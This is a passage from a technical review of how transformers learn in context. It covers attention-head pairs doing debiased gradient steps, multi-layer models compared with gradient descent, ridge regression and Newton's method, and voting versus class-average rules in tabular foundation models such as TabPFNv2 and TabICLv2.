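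The second part of the theorem shows that, among models whose heads all have γ of the same magnitude, with at least one positive and one negative, the approximate loss is lowest in the limit of small scores. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved this for the true loss, but they show that the two losses are close when the weights are small. The theorem therefore supports the experiments but does not prove that training must end in that limit.

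The third part compares the optimal debiased step with the Bayes predictor, which makes the best possible use of the examples. It applies when the numbers of features and examples grow together in a fixed ratio ξ = d/N, the labels are noisy, and σ² + 1/ξ is greater than 1. The ratio of the two errors is then at most

1 + 1 / [σ²(1 + ξσ²)(1 + σ² + 1/ξ)].

With the values from the main experiment, this bound is about 2.1. He and colleagues describe the model as nearly optimal "up to a proportional factor", which is accurate but generous, because both errors include the noise in the query's own label, which no method can predict. Without that noise, one debiased step has an error of 0.14, ten times the roughly 0.014 we calculate for the Bayes predictor. Reducing the noise variance to 0.01 raises the bound to about 12. With no noise, least squares recovers β exactly from five or more examples,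 but one gradient step still leaves an error because it does not correct for chance correlations among the examples' features, even with a second head in the same layer.

### Longer inputs and correlated features

Softmax weights always add up to 1, so a trained pair still divides by the right number when the input gets longer. Models trained on 40 examples kept improving as He and colleagues increased the number to 100. The improvement has a limit because the step size stays at the value suited to 40 examples, which would leave an error of (1 − 0.887)², or about 0.013, even with unlimited examples.

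The error of linear attention began to rise beyond 40 examples. He et al. attribute this to a divisor that stays fixed at the training length, so that 80 examples give a sum about twice as large as it should be. The linear models in the previous section divide by the actual number of examples, so they do not have this problem.

In another experiment, the five features were correlated, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours that halved with each further step. The pair survived, but the score matrices changed from ±γI to ±γΩ, where Ω is close to the inverse of

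(1 + 1/N)Σ + ((tr Σ + dσ²)/N)I.

Here Σ is the features' covariance matrix and tr Σ is the sum of its diagonal entries. As in linear attention, the weights encode information about the data's covariance. The correction matters because the trained matrices and the corrected inverse both have small non-zero values for features two places apart, where the plain inverse Σ⁻¹ has zeros. He and colleagues present this match as a conjecture supported by their measurements.

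### Heads that serve two tasks

He et al. also gave each example two labels. The first depended on features 1 to 4 and the second on features 3 to 6, with the same coefficients for the shared features. What the heads learned depended on how many there were.

- One head acted as a single smoother for both tasks, with slightly larger score multipliers for the shared features (0.5 against 0.42).
- Two heads formed one pair that served both tasks, again with a small preference for the shared features.
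- Four heads formed two pairs, each of which used only the features relevant to its own task.

Three heads are too few to form two separate pairs, but the model still closely approximated the same two predictors. One head was positive for both tasks, one was negative for both, and the third was negative for the first task and positive for the second. The following weights, chosen for illustration, show how this is possible.

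| Head | Score multiplier, features 1–2 | Features 3–4 | Features 5–6 | Output to task 1 | Output to task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

For small scores, the model weights each feature by the sum over heads of score multiplier times output multiplier. For task 1, features 1–2 get 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, features 3–4 get 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and features 5–6 get 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. For task 2, the sums for the same pairs are 0, 3 and 3. The output multipliers for each task sum to zero across heads, so the average labels cancel. With all the scores scaled down and the outputs scaled up, the three heads compute two debiased gradient steps, one for each task.

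Head C has no single sign, and none of the three heads serves only one task. He and colleagues call this superposition, meaning that several functions are stored in shared components. They studied only this small case, and the learned pattern varied between runs. The case is still a clear example of a linear computation that we can describe exactly for the layer but not by assigning each head a separate function.

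### What carries over to classification

He and colleagues did not train classifiers, but the algebra of the pair applies to labels of +1 and −1. If N₁ examples belong to class 1 and N₀ to class 0, the pair's output is

2cγ (2N₁N₀/N²)(m̂₁ − m̂₀)·x_q.

The pair applies the difference between the class averages to the query, whatever the class sizes, as a single head with small scores does. The average label also cancels in the pair, so a chance majority of one class doesn't bias the decision as it does with a single head.

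The pair still lacks a threshold because, like a single head, it centres the examples but not the query. In regression this is correct as long as the true rule passes through the origin, as it does in He and colleagues' data. If every label included a constant, the pair would remove it without adding it back. In Task A, an ideal pair of this kind would classify about 60 per cent of queries correctly, far fewer than Chaudhry and Gadkari's network.

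However, a pair could form the second stage of the two-layer centring design described earlier. Each head would contribute half of the signed margin, and together they would cancel the average label, which a single softmax head could not do there.

If Chaudhry and Gadkari's network contains such a pair, the negative head would count as suppressing if judged only by its output direction, although its evidence has the same sign as its partner's. Removing it would take away its share of the evidence and also introduce an error. In He and colleagues' two-head model, the remaining head would keep half the slope but add 3.5 times the average label, an error with a standard deviation of about 0.6. A large drop in accuracy after such an ablation would therefore not show that the head had opposed a wrong answer. The negative head of a pair also works differently from the heads that lower particular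 answers in other tasks, because it subtracts the same average label whatever the query is.

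## Linear regression over several layers: which algorithm is learned

One attention layer can take a single gradient step, which leaves an error if the examples' features are correlated, even by chance. Transformers with more layers make smaller errors, and many researchers think this is because each layer refines the previous layer's estimate. This explanation is the main alternative to the voting account, since later layers would correct what the first-layer heads write.

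The question goes back to *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, in which Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2-style transformers on linear functions of 20 features. They drew the inputs and the true weights w from a standard Gaussian and set each label to w·x, without noise. The transformers' errors were comparable to those of exact least squares.

A single gradient step cannot explain this result. One of Garg and colleagues' baselines estimates w as such a step does, by averaging the products yᵢxᵢ. We calculate that with 40 examples this estimate leaves an error of about half the variance of the labels, or a third with the best step size. Least squares becomes exact at 20 examples.

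### What a second step adds

Take three examples, (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, −1), whose labels equal their first feature, so that the correct weights are (1, 0). Let b be the average of yᵢxᵢ and S the matrix of average products of the features:

b = (2, 1) and S = [2 1; 1 2].

Each gradient step of size η changes the weights from w to w + η(b − Sw). With η = ½, the first step from w = 0 gives (1, 0.5). The second feature has no effect on the label, but it gets a weight of 0.5 because it is correlated with the first.

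| Example | Label | Prediction after step 1 | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

The second step averages the products of these errors and the features, which gives (−0.5, −1). Half of that is (−0.25, −0.5), so the new weights are (0.75, 0). They are still too small, but the second feature no longer affects the prediction.

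For a query at (−1, 3), the correct answer is −1. The first step contributes +0.5, which has the wrong sign, and the second contributes −1.25. The residual stream adds them to give −0.75. The second contribution depends on the first step's predictions for the examples. The network must first write these predictions at the examples' own positions so that the next layer can average errors instead of labels.

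We can test this causally by removing the first layer's output at the examples' positions while keeping it at the query's. The second layer in this design will then average the original labels again and contribute +0.5 instead of −1.25. If the first layer's output at the query were already the decision, this intervention would have little effect.

### Gradient descent with changing features

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that one layer of linear attention can subtract a gradient step's predictions from the labels at every position. Stacking K such layers gives K steps. They then trained linear-attention models on problems with ten features and ten examples to see whether training finds this solution.

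For one layer, the evidence is unusually direct. Over 10,000 new problems, the trained model and a gradient step made nearly the same predictions, and their predictions changed in nearly the same way when the query changed. Because different computations can produce the same predictions, von Oswald and colleagues also compared the trained weights with weights constructed to perform the gradient step. The two sets matched after a simple rescaling, and a model that used their average had the same loss.

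Deeper models did better than the same number of gradient steps. von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant they call GD++ described them well. In GD++, each layer also changes the features:

xⱼ ← (I − γXXᵀ)xⱼ,

where XXᵀ is the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the examples. This shrinks the features most in the directions where they vary most. In the three-example problem, the mean square of the features is 3 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). Setting γ to about 0.058 makes the two equal, and a single gradient step of the right size then gives the exact weights.

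A two-layer model that applied the same layer twice matched GD++ almost perfectly once γ and the step size were tuned. A five-layer model needed a separate γ and step size for each layer. Its predictions also matched, but averaging its weights with the constructed ones raised the loss, so the evidence that it learned the same algorithm is weaker than for one layer. Models with softmax and layer normalisation also agreed less closely with gradient descent.

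von Oswald and colleagues also trained a two-layer model on inputs that, as in Chaudhry and Gadkari's interleaved variant, place features and labels at separate positions. Its error fell to that of one gradient step, not two. Before the improvement, the first layer's output at each position had become sensitive to the next position, which suggests that this layer was joining each label to its features. Training took about ten times as long as with joined inputs and varied greatly between random seeds. Chaudhry and Gadkari's interleaved networks may therefore have stayed at chance because training stopped too early.

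### Ridge regression and its intermediate results

Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the squared error. This keeps the weights small and gives the solution

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the examples and Xᵀy is the sum of yᵢxᵢ. With λ = 0 this is least squares. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a transformer can update the matrix inverse one example at a time using the Sherman–Morrison formula, which avoids inverting a matrix from scratch.

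They then compared trained models with standard methods by their predictions and by the weights that best reproduce those predictions. On noiseless problems with eight features, the squared difference between the predictions of a 16-layer model and those of least squares was at most 0.01. With fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the model's predictions followed the shortest one, which is also the one least squares uses. When the labels were noisy, the closest match was ridge regression with the optimal λ, equal to the noise variance divided by the variance of the true weights.

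The best-matching algorithm also depended on depth. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, although the match was not very close. Models with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more resembled least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to recover Xᵀy and the least-squares weights from the models' activations. In a problem with four features, Xᵀy became readable around layer 7 and the least-squares weights around layer 12. Probes did much worse at recovering Xᵀy from a control model for which every problem had the same weight vector.

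This order fits the idea that layers build on one another, but gradient descent, ridge regression and Newton's method all use Xᵀy to compute the weights, so the order does not distinguish between them. The probes also needed a hidden layer to work well, so the models encoded the two quantities nonlinearly, unlike the theoretical constructions. Like the logit lens, the probes give only correlational evidence.

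### Newton-like iteration

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that trained transformers improve too quickly from layer to layer to be running gradient descent. Their alternative is a form of Newton's method that repeatedly improves an estimate M of the inverse of S:

M ← 2M − MSM, with w = Mb.

Each iteration squares the remaining error in each direction. Starting from an error of one half, three iterations reduce it to 1/256, while three gradient steps that each halve the error reduce it to 1/16.

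Fu and colleagues used 12-layer models with eight heads per layer, 20 features and up to 40 examples. They trained a new output map for each layer, then found how many steps of each algorithm gave the most similar prediction errors. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer matched about three more Newton iterations than the layer before. Gradient descent could also match the later layers, but the number of steps it needed grew exponentially with depth.

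A harder test used features with a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the others. The directions changed from problem to problem, as in Kumano's tasks. Twelve gradient steps of the best fixed size would leave about 79 per cent of the error in each direction. The transformer performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge.

This is strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, but Fu and colleagues do not claim that the network runs Newton's method specifically. BFGS, another method that uses curvature, matched the network in a similar way. Fu and colleagues' proof that transformers can run Newton's method uses one layer per iteration, plus eight layers to start and finish. A 12-layer network built this way could run only four iterations, so the trained network must be using a different computation to match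 21 iterations.

GD++ can also converge this fast. It changes the features in a way that turns S into an expression containing S³, so the highest power of S can triple with every layer. In ordinary gradient descent, the highest power grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Fu and colleagues note that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found a variant of gradient descent that imitates Newton's method. Whether such a network uses a first-order or a second-order method depends partly on whether we count the changes to the features as part of the gradient step.

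### Why matching predictions do not identify the algorithm

All these methods apply some function of S to b. Along a direction where the features have mean square s, the methods differ only in the share of the correct weight they recover. The shares for the three-example problem are given below.

| Method | Share recovered | At s = 3 | At s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four gradient steps, η = 0.5 | 1 − (1 − ηs)⁴ | 0.94 | 0.94 |
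| Ridge regression, λ = 0.3 | s / (s + λ/3) | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Four Newton iterations, starting from M = 0.2S | 1 − (1 − 0.2s²)¹⁶ | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The three sets of predictions differ by a few per cent, even though the calculations have little in common. If researchers also choose the number of steps, step size or penalty that fits best, they will often find a good match. The methods are easier to tell apart on data with very unequal variances, so Fu and colleagues' harder test is more informative than their main one.

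Their twelve-layer models with one head per layer also matched least squares, provided that the vectors had 32 or 64 dimensions. A transformer with enough layers can therefore combine the evidence without using several heads in parallel.

### Proofs that a transformer could choose an algorithm

In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai and colleagues (2023) prove that transformers can approximate ridge regression to any accuracy. With a number of layers that grows only logarithmically, a transformer can bring its error to within order dσ²/N of the noise level, which is the best rate any method can achieve. Here d is the number of features, σ² is the noise variance and N is the number of examples.

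They also prove that one transformer can choose between algorithms. When the noise level differs from problem to problem, no single ridge penalty suits them all. The constructed network fits several ridge regressions to part of the examples, measures their errors on the rest, and uses the one with the smallest error. This selection takes place in the network's activations, while its weights stay fixed.

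This proves what some set of weights can represent. A trained network could behave as if it had chosen a penalty even if it didn't run the candidates side by side. To show that it uses this construction, a researcher would have to find the candidates' separate predictions inside the network and change the choice by altering one of their validation errors.

### Failures outside the training data

A transformer that had learned least squares as a general procedure should work on any inputs of the right size. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) tested this with 20 features and 40 examples. They confined the training inputs to a random ten-dimensional subspace, then tested the transformer on inputs from the ten-dimensional subspace at right angles to it. Least squares works equally well in both subspaces. The transformer did well in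 the first and badly in the second, and its error rose gradually as the inputs moved from one to the other.

Hill and colleagues also found a sign of the failure in the network's activations. On prompts like those in training, the vectors just before the output map varied mostly along the same two directions. A test based on these directions accepted 94 per cent of new prompts from the training subspace but only 19 per cent of those from the other subspace. For a network trained on all 20 directions, the test accepted more than 90 per cent of prompts from each subspace.

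The results rule out least squares as a general procedure, but the network may still perform it inside the subspace that contains its training inputs. The training loss does not depend on how the network treats directions outside that subspace, so a layer that takes perfect gradient steps inside it may do anything outside it. Hill and colleagues got similar results when they restricted the true weights instead. In that case even an ideal learner would fail on weights outside the subspace, because training would have taught it that they do not occur. Magen and Vardi's linear classifiers benefit from learning a subspace in this way.

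Hill and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They compared the transformer with least squares applied only to the part of each input inside the training subspace, and the two behaved differently. But that baseline completely removes the part outside the subspace. Training does not require a network to do this, and the outside part may disturb the rest of the network's computation.

von Oswald and colleagues' own tests show that gradient descent can fail outside the training range too. When they used larger inputs than in training, the losses of the trained layer and of gradient descent rose together, because the step size was now too large. A failure on unfamiliar data can therefore be evidence for a particular algorithm if the algorithm fails in the same way.

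A second finding, that the networks only approximate these algorithms, is harder to answer. Even on familiar inputs, Hill and colleagues' transformers had errors several orders of magnitude larger than those of least squares once there were more examples than features. Liu, Grogan and colleagues report in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* that transformers' mean squared error levels off at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent. The models also had difficulty learning element-wise multiplication precisely. These results are compatible with the agreement to within 0.01 that Akyürek and colleagues found.

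### Closed forms, mirror descent and pretrained models

Two papers on regression with a single feature examine whether training produces a closed formula rather than an iterative method. The formula for the slope contains a division, which layer normalisation can perform. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a network that works this way and reports trained networks that mainly use the same mechanism. Those networks were trained to predict the least-squares estimate rather than the true label, with a penalty that favours sparse weights. They also used another mechanism to improve the fit, and other networks may have learned different solutions.

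In the other paper, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), the output map reads all 51 input positions. The query's position contributes a line with almost exactly the least-squares slope, but slightly too high or too low. The 50 examples' positions correct the constant. A linear classifier could work the same way, with one component supplying the weighted sum and another the threshold.

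*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies sequences in which each symbol depends on one of the m symbols before it. The network has to infer how often each lag (the distance back to the relevant symbol) occurs. The paper's three-layer construction has one head per layer.

1. The first layer's attention weights give the probability that each lag produced the current symbol.
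2. The second layer averages these probabilities over the sequence.
3. The third layer multiplies the averages by a constant β and applies a softmax. The result is its attention to each lag.

With two lags, the log-odds of lag 1 against lag 2 are β times the difference between their averages. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.4 and β is 10, the log-odds are 2, and the odds are about 7 to 1. This calculation is one step of mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent that keeps the estimates positive and summing to 1.

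The model sums evidence linearly, as in the voting account, but over positions in the second layer rather than heads in the first. The first head's evidence is in its attention weights, and its OV circuit only records how much attention each lag received. Measuring OV alignment could therefore miss this evidence entirely. The attention patterns and predictions of trained models closely matched the construction, and deeper models performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent.

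A more general account describes any effect of the examples as a temporary change to the MLP's weights. Suppose that the attention layer passes the vector a to the MLP without the examples and a′ with them. If W is the MLP's first matrix, then

Wa′ = (W + ΔW)a, with ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

*Learning without training* (2025) develops this identity into a sequence of implicit weight updates, one for each item in the input. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend it to later layers and to blocks with layer normalisation, and check it on linear regression. But the identity holds regardless of what a network has learned, so we cannot use it to determine whether the network uses gradient descent, Newton's method or something else.

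There is much less evidence that pretrained language models learn in context by gradient descent. Fu and colleagues cite two papers from 2023 that disagree. Dai and colleagues concluded that such models behave much like models fine-tuned by gradient descent, while Lingfeng Shen, Mishra and Khashabi argued that real language models do not learn in context this way. An Alignment Forum post, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, criticizes von Oswald and colleagues' abstract for seeming to promise an explanation of how GPT learns from a few examples. But in their introduction, von Oswald and colleagues say only that their findings probably explain a limited part of a complex process.

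### From a number to a two-class decision

A classifier needs only the correct sign, so some of the errors above do not affect its decisions. After two gradient steps in the worked example, the weights were (0.75, 0) instead of (1, 0), so every regression prediction was 25 per cent too small, but every sign was correct. A squared error of 10⁻⁵ would also move few queries across a boundary.

Convergence to least squares is less desirable in classification. Inverting S removes all the error in noiseless regression, but in Task A it amplifies the noise, because the clouds overlap and S comes from only 32 examples. We estimate that exact least squares with a constant term would classify only about 71 per cent of queries correctly. Chaudhry and Gadkari's networks reached 78.3 per cent, so they were not computing exact least squares.

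The second step also changes if the network is minimising log loss, as in logistic regression. Suppose an example with label +1 already has a score of 3. Least squares gives an error of −2 and lowers the score, whereas log loss gives an error of about +0.05 and still raises it slightly. A network that runs gradient descent on log loss therefore has to pass its scores through an S-shaped function before the next step. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) gives a construction for second-order steps on logistic regression.

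Changing the features, as GD++ does, could be more useful in Task A. The common shift makes the features' mean square about 145 along its direction, compared with 1 to 2 in the other directions. A layer that removed this direction from every point would remove the shift without computing a threshold, but it would also remove about one sixteenth of the signal. If the next layer then compared class averages in the remaining directions, we calculate that it would classify about 78 per cent of queries correctly, almost exactly the accuracy Chaudhry and Gadkari measured.

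With linear attention and a fixed γ, however, a layer can cancel only shifts of one length. At three times the usual length, the mean square is about 1,300, and the same layer would multiply the shift by about −8. Softmax and normalisation would change these numbers, but a network that relied on this method could fail on large shifts, as theirs did.

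## Tabular models that vote over rows or compare class averages

Several regression algorithms can make almost the same predictions from the same examples, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which one a transformer uses. The same problem arises with the larger transformers that people use to classify real data. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compares three such models. The models are about equally accurate, but different simple rules describe them. One behaves as if it took a vote among the labelled examples, and another as if it chose the class whose average is nearest to the query.

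### Three models for tables

A tabular foundation model takes a whole table as input. Some rows, the examples, have labels, and the model predicts the labels of the other rows, the queries, without changing its weights. As *Thinking in Depth* (2026) defines it, a tabular foundation model learns from many tasks with different features and targets, whereas Chaudhry and Gadkari trained a separate network for each task. The TabPFN family is trained on synthetic tables. According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), these tables come from structural causal models, systems of variables in which some variables determine others.

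Each of the three models has a main stack of 12 layers, numbered from 0, but they process the table differently.

- **TabPFNv2** has 7.2 million weights and keeps a separate vector for every cell. Each layer has two kinds of attention. One lets cells in the same row exchange information, and the other lets cells in the same column exchange information across rows, through six heads.
- **Mitra** has 75.7 million weights and also works cell by cell. It keeps each row's label in a slot of its own, whereas TabPFNv2 mixes the labels into the feature vectors.
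- **TabICLv2** has 27.6 million weights and compresses each row into one vector before it compares rows. *TabICL* (2025) describes this step for the original version. The model adds four trainable vectors to each row, a transformer mixes them with the row's cells, and the four results together form the row's vector. In the new version, as *TabICLv2* (2026) explains, 12 layers with eight heads each then compare the rows, and a final MLP outputs the class probabilities.

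On 49 classification tables, TabPFNv2 had an average accuracy of 85.4 per cent, Mitra 86.0 per cent and TabICLv2 86.4 per cent. TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 predicted the same label for 93 per cent of the queries.

### A vote among the labelled rows

To find out where TabPFNv2 forms its answer, Biloš and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer on the examples' vectors and tested it on the queries' vectors. At layer 8 the probe was 47 per cent accurate, slightly worse than always choosing the largest class. At layer 9 accuracy jumped to 78 per cent. The examples' vectors contain their labels from the start, so the probe can learn how the model represents a label. The jump therefore probably marks where the queries' vectors receive labels in the same form.

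Attention across rows is also sharpest at layer 9. Biloš and colleagues used it to calculate a vote for each class c:

p̂(c) = (1/H) Σₕ Σᵢ aᵢ⁽ʰ⁾ · 1[yᵢ = c].

Here H is the number of heads, aᵢ⁽ʰ⁾ is the attention from the query to example i in head h, and the last factor is 1 if example i has label c and 0 otherwise. If a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three examples with labels 1, 0 and 1, class 1 gets 0.7 of that head's vote.

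These votes had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's predicted probabilities. The correlation was 0.93 for tables with two classes and 0.80 for those with ten. Biloš and colleagues attribute the rest of the signal to the MLPs in the last three layers. The class with the most votes was correct for 80.4 per cent of queries, five points below the model's accuracy. This gap exceeds the three-point limit they set for a faithful description, but they count the rule as passing on tables with few classes, where the gap is about two points.

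Biloš and colleagues then tested the vote causally by giving every example the same weight at layer 9. On ten tables, accuracy fell from 87 to 49 per cent. This is about the level expected from a voting rule, because a vote with equal weights depends only on the class frequencies and always picks the largest class. But removing the MLP from a single layer was just as damaging, reducing average accuracy to about 42 per cent. They conclude that attention at layer 9 is necessary but not sufficient.

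On average, distance between the layer-8 vectors explained 48 per cent of the variation in layer-9 attention, while distance between the raw features explained 22 per cent. The earlier layers therefore seem to compute much of the similarity measure that the vote uses, and the model does not weight examples by a fixed distance between their features.

A vote is close to a linear rule only if the attention scores are close together, and at layer 9 they are not. The average entropy of the weights corresponds to an even spread over about six rows. Biloš and colleagues also report that the largest weight averages 0.925. These two figures cannot describe the same typical head, but both imply that each answer depends mostly on a few examples, so the boundary between the classes can curve around individual examples. The regression version of TabPFNv2 spreads its attention much more widely, with a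 largest weight of about 0.26. Making the weights equal at layer 9 harmed it less, reducing the share of variance it explained from 79 to 59 per cent.

### Votes by examples and votes by heads

In layer 9 of TabPFNv2, each example votes for its own label, weighted by the attention it receives. In the voting account of Chaudhry and Gadkari's network, the votes come from the heads, and the sign and size of a head's vote depend on its output matrix as well as its attention. Chaudhry and Gadkari can therefore propose that heads vote while rejecting a kernel smoother, in which examples vote.

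The two votes can disagree. Suppose head A gives 80 per cent of its attention to examples of class 1 and 20 per cent to class 0, while head B gives 30 and 70 per cent. With labels of +1 and −1, head A's vote is +0.6 and head B's is −0.4. The formula above averages over heads, which gives +0.1 and class 1. But if the output matrices multiply the two results by 0.5 and 2, the heads contribute +0.3 and −0.8, and the network's total favours class 0. If the multipliers are 1 and −1, the contributions are +0.6 and +0.4, so both heads favour class 1.

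For each layer-9 head, Biloš and colleagues correlated the examples' vote in that head with the model's prediction and, in a separate test, removed the head's output. They used ten tables for each test.

| Head | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest | Accuracy lost without the head (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0.41 | −0.43 | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.4 |
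| 3 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.19 | −0.62 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.0 |

The paper's figures show that the heads' correlations differ from the average by much more than the 0.05 to 0.10 stated in its text. Head 4 has a correlation of 0.82 on a table of credit applications and −0.62 on one of liver patients. No single head is essential, since even removing head 0 lowers performance by only about three points on average.

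Here, a head's correlation with the prediction is a poor guide to its causal effect. Heads 0 and 3 correlate with the prediction almost equally well, yet removing head 0 harms performance ten times as much as removing head 3. Heads 3 and 5 may duplicate evidence that other heads supply, but only removing several heads together would reveal this.

A negative correlation means that a head attends more to examples whose labels the model does not predict. It does not show that the head suppresses the right answer either, because a head whose output matrix reverses the labels still forwards evidence for the model's answer, as the negative head does in He and colleagues' regression pairs. To find out whether heads 1 and 4 suppress the right answer, a researcher would have to measure what they write.

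The numbering also applies only to this version of the model. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies which components matter causally in the newer, 24-layer TabPFN-2.5, which Biloš and colleagues left out for licensing reasons.

### The nearer of two averages

Biloš and colleagues propose a different rule for TabICLv2. The rule takes the row vectors after the last layer, averages those of each class's examples, and gives the query the label of the nearest average.

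With two classes, this is a linear rule for the same reason as the LLR of two round clouds: the query's squared length appears in both distances and cancels. If z is the query's vector and c₁ and c₀ are the class averages, the query is nearer to c₁ when

2(c₁ − c₀)·z > ‖c₁‖² − ‖c₀‖².

For the four examples at the start, halving both sides gives the weights (3, 2) and the threshold 14.5, as before. Comparing distances therefore provides the threshold that a single attention head could not.

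*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) gives the same derivation for any number of classes. Class k gets the score 2cₖ·z − ‖cₖ‖², and the boundary between any two classes is flat. The boundary is also flat if we compare angles instead of distances, but it then passes through the origin.

But the rule is linear in z, not necessarily in the raw features. Suppose rows have a single feature x, with class 1 at −3 and 3 and class 0 at −1 and 1. Both class averages are zero, so comparing them can't separate the classes. If the network represents each row as z = (x, x²), the averages become (0, 9) and (0, 1), and the rule chooses class 1 when x² exceeds 5. This linear boundary in z corresponds to two thresholds in x, at about −2.24 and 2.24. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* suggests that a linear rule can work well because the network can learn all the necessary non-linearity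 in the representation. In TabICLv2, the representation also depends on the other rows, so the same row can get a different z in another table.

On TabICLv2's final vectors, choosing the class with the nearest average was correct for 85.4 per cent of queries, one point below the model, and agreed with the model on 92 per cent. This rule reproduces the model's probabilities much less well. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 4 points for the model and 46 for the rule.

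A linear probe can read much of the class structure from the row vectors before they enter the 12 main layers, which hold 95 per cent of the model's weights. The probe reached 81 per cent accuracy at that point. Labels may already have shaped these vectors, because *TabICLv2* describes a "target-aware embedding" separate from the label input at the in-context stage. The accuracy of the nearest-average rule rose from 73.5 per cent before the main layers to 85.4 per cent after the last one.

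No single layer is responsible for that improvement. When Biloš and colleagues made attention uniform in one layer or two neighbouring layers, average accuracy fell by at most four points, but it fell by 29 points when they did so in all 12 layers. Testing one layer at a time would have suggested that attention in these layers hardly matters.

The close match does not prove that the network compares averages. On the same final vectors, a vote among the five nearest examples scored 85.6 per cent and a newly trained linear classifier scored 85.9 per cent. If each class forms a compact group, all these methods give similar answers.

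The groups could also be a by-product of how the model produces its output. Its final MLP is the same for every table, so the network has to move each query into a region that the MLP associates with the right class. If it also moves each example into the region for that example's known label, the class averages will lie in those regions. The nearest average will then predict the answer well even if no component calculates the averages.

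### Exchanging the rules between models

If the two rules described the models equally well, either rule should work on either model. Biloš and colleagues tested this by applying each rule to each model's internal vectors or attention weights.

| Model | Own accuracy (%) | Attention vote (%) | Five nearest examples (%) | Nearest class average (%) | New linear classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
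| TabPFNv2 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 54.7 | 52.3 | 61.7 |
| TabICLv2 | 86.4 | 47.0 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Mitra | 86.0 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 76.9 | 77.6 |

The nearest-average rule loses 33 points on TabPFNv2, and the vote loses 40 points on TabICLv2. The results for the new linear classifier suggest that the two models arrange their final vectors differently. The classes are almost linearly separable in TabICLv2's final vectors but not in TabPFNv2's.

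Part of the 33-point loss may come from the choice of layer. In TabPFNv2, the linear probe's accuracy was about 80 per cent at layer 10 but only 60 per cent at the last layer, where Biloš and colleagues tested the class averages. For the vote on TabICLv2, they used the layer with the sharpest attention for each table. Choosing the layer by accuracy instead reduced the loss from 40 to 26 points.

The failed vote also does not rule out that examples in TabICLv2 contribute through attention. The vote averages attention over heads and ignores the heads' outputs, so it can miss a calculation that attention performs. In He and colleagues' pair, for instance, averaging the two heads' weights gives every example almost the same weight. The vote would therefore return roughly the average label, although the prediction comes from the difference between the heads. A fairer test would weight each head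 by its output.

The attention vote fits Mitra better than the other rules do, but only partly. It correlates with Mitra's predictions at 0.89 and loses 4.5 points of accuracy. Biloš and colleagues suggest that the loss comes from attention between the cells of a row, which mixes labels and features before the vote. They say the 4.5-point gap fails their standard, but TabPFNv2's gap on the full benchmark is larger. The other rules lose only seven to nine points on Mitra, so its internal vectors separate the hypotheses less sharply. In the newer version of Mitra, the vote works best at the last layer instead of an earlier one.

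Biloš and colleagues caution that their rules are simple descriptions of input–output behaviour that further tests can refute, "not claims about internal computation". Other parts of their paper go further and present the rules as different algorithms.

Such descriptions can be used to predict failures. Biloš and colleagues flipped the labels of the 15 per cent of examples that were most central, which should corrupt a vote among similar rows. TabPFNv2 lost 3.7 points, TabICLv2 3.3 and Mitra 2.8. They also replaced each feature's values with their ranks, which distorts distances. With this change, TabPFNv2 lost 8 points, TabICLv2 10 and Mitra less than one.

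The researchers also trained an ordinary neural network on the altered examples. It lost less than TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 in both tests, which they take as support for their rules. But XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, lost 4.8 and 7.6 points, so a model can be vulnerable to these changes without using either rule. The tests also don't clearly distinguish voting from comparing averages, since both changes harmed both TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2.

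### Kernel smoothing as a theory of in-context learning

The vote among examples is a case of kernel smoothing, which Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, proposed as an explanation of how language models learn from examples. In their account, the prediction for a query x is

ŷ = Σ yᵢK(x, xᵢ) / Σ K(x, xᵢ),

where the kernel K measures the similarity between the query and an example. If K is the exponential of an attention score, this is exactly what one softmax head computes when its values are the labels.

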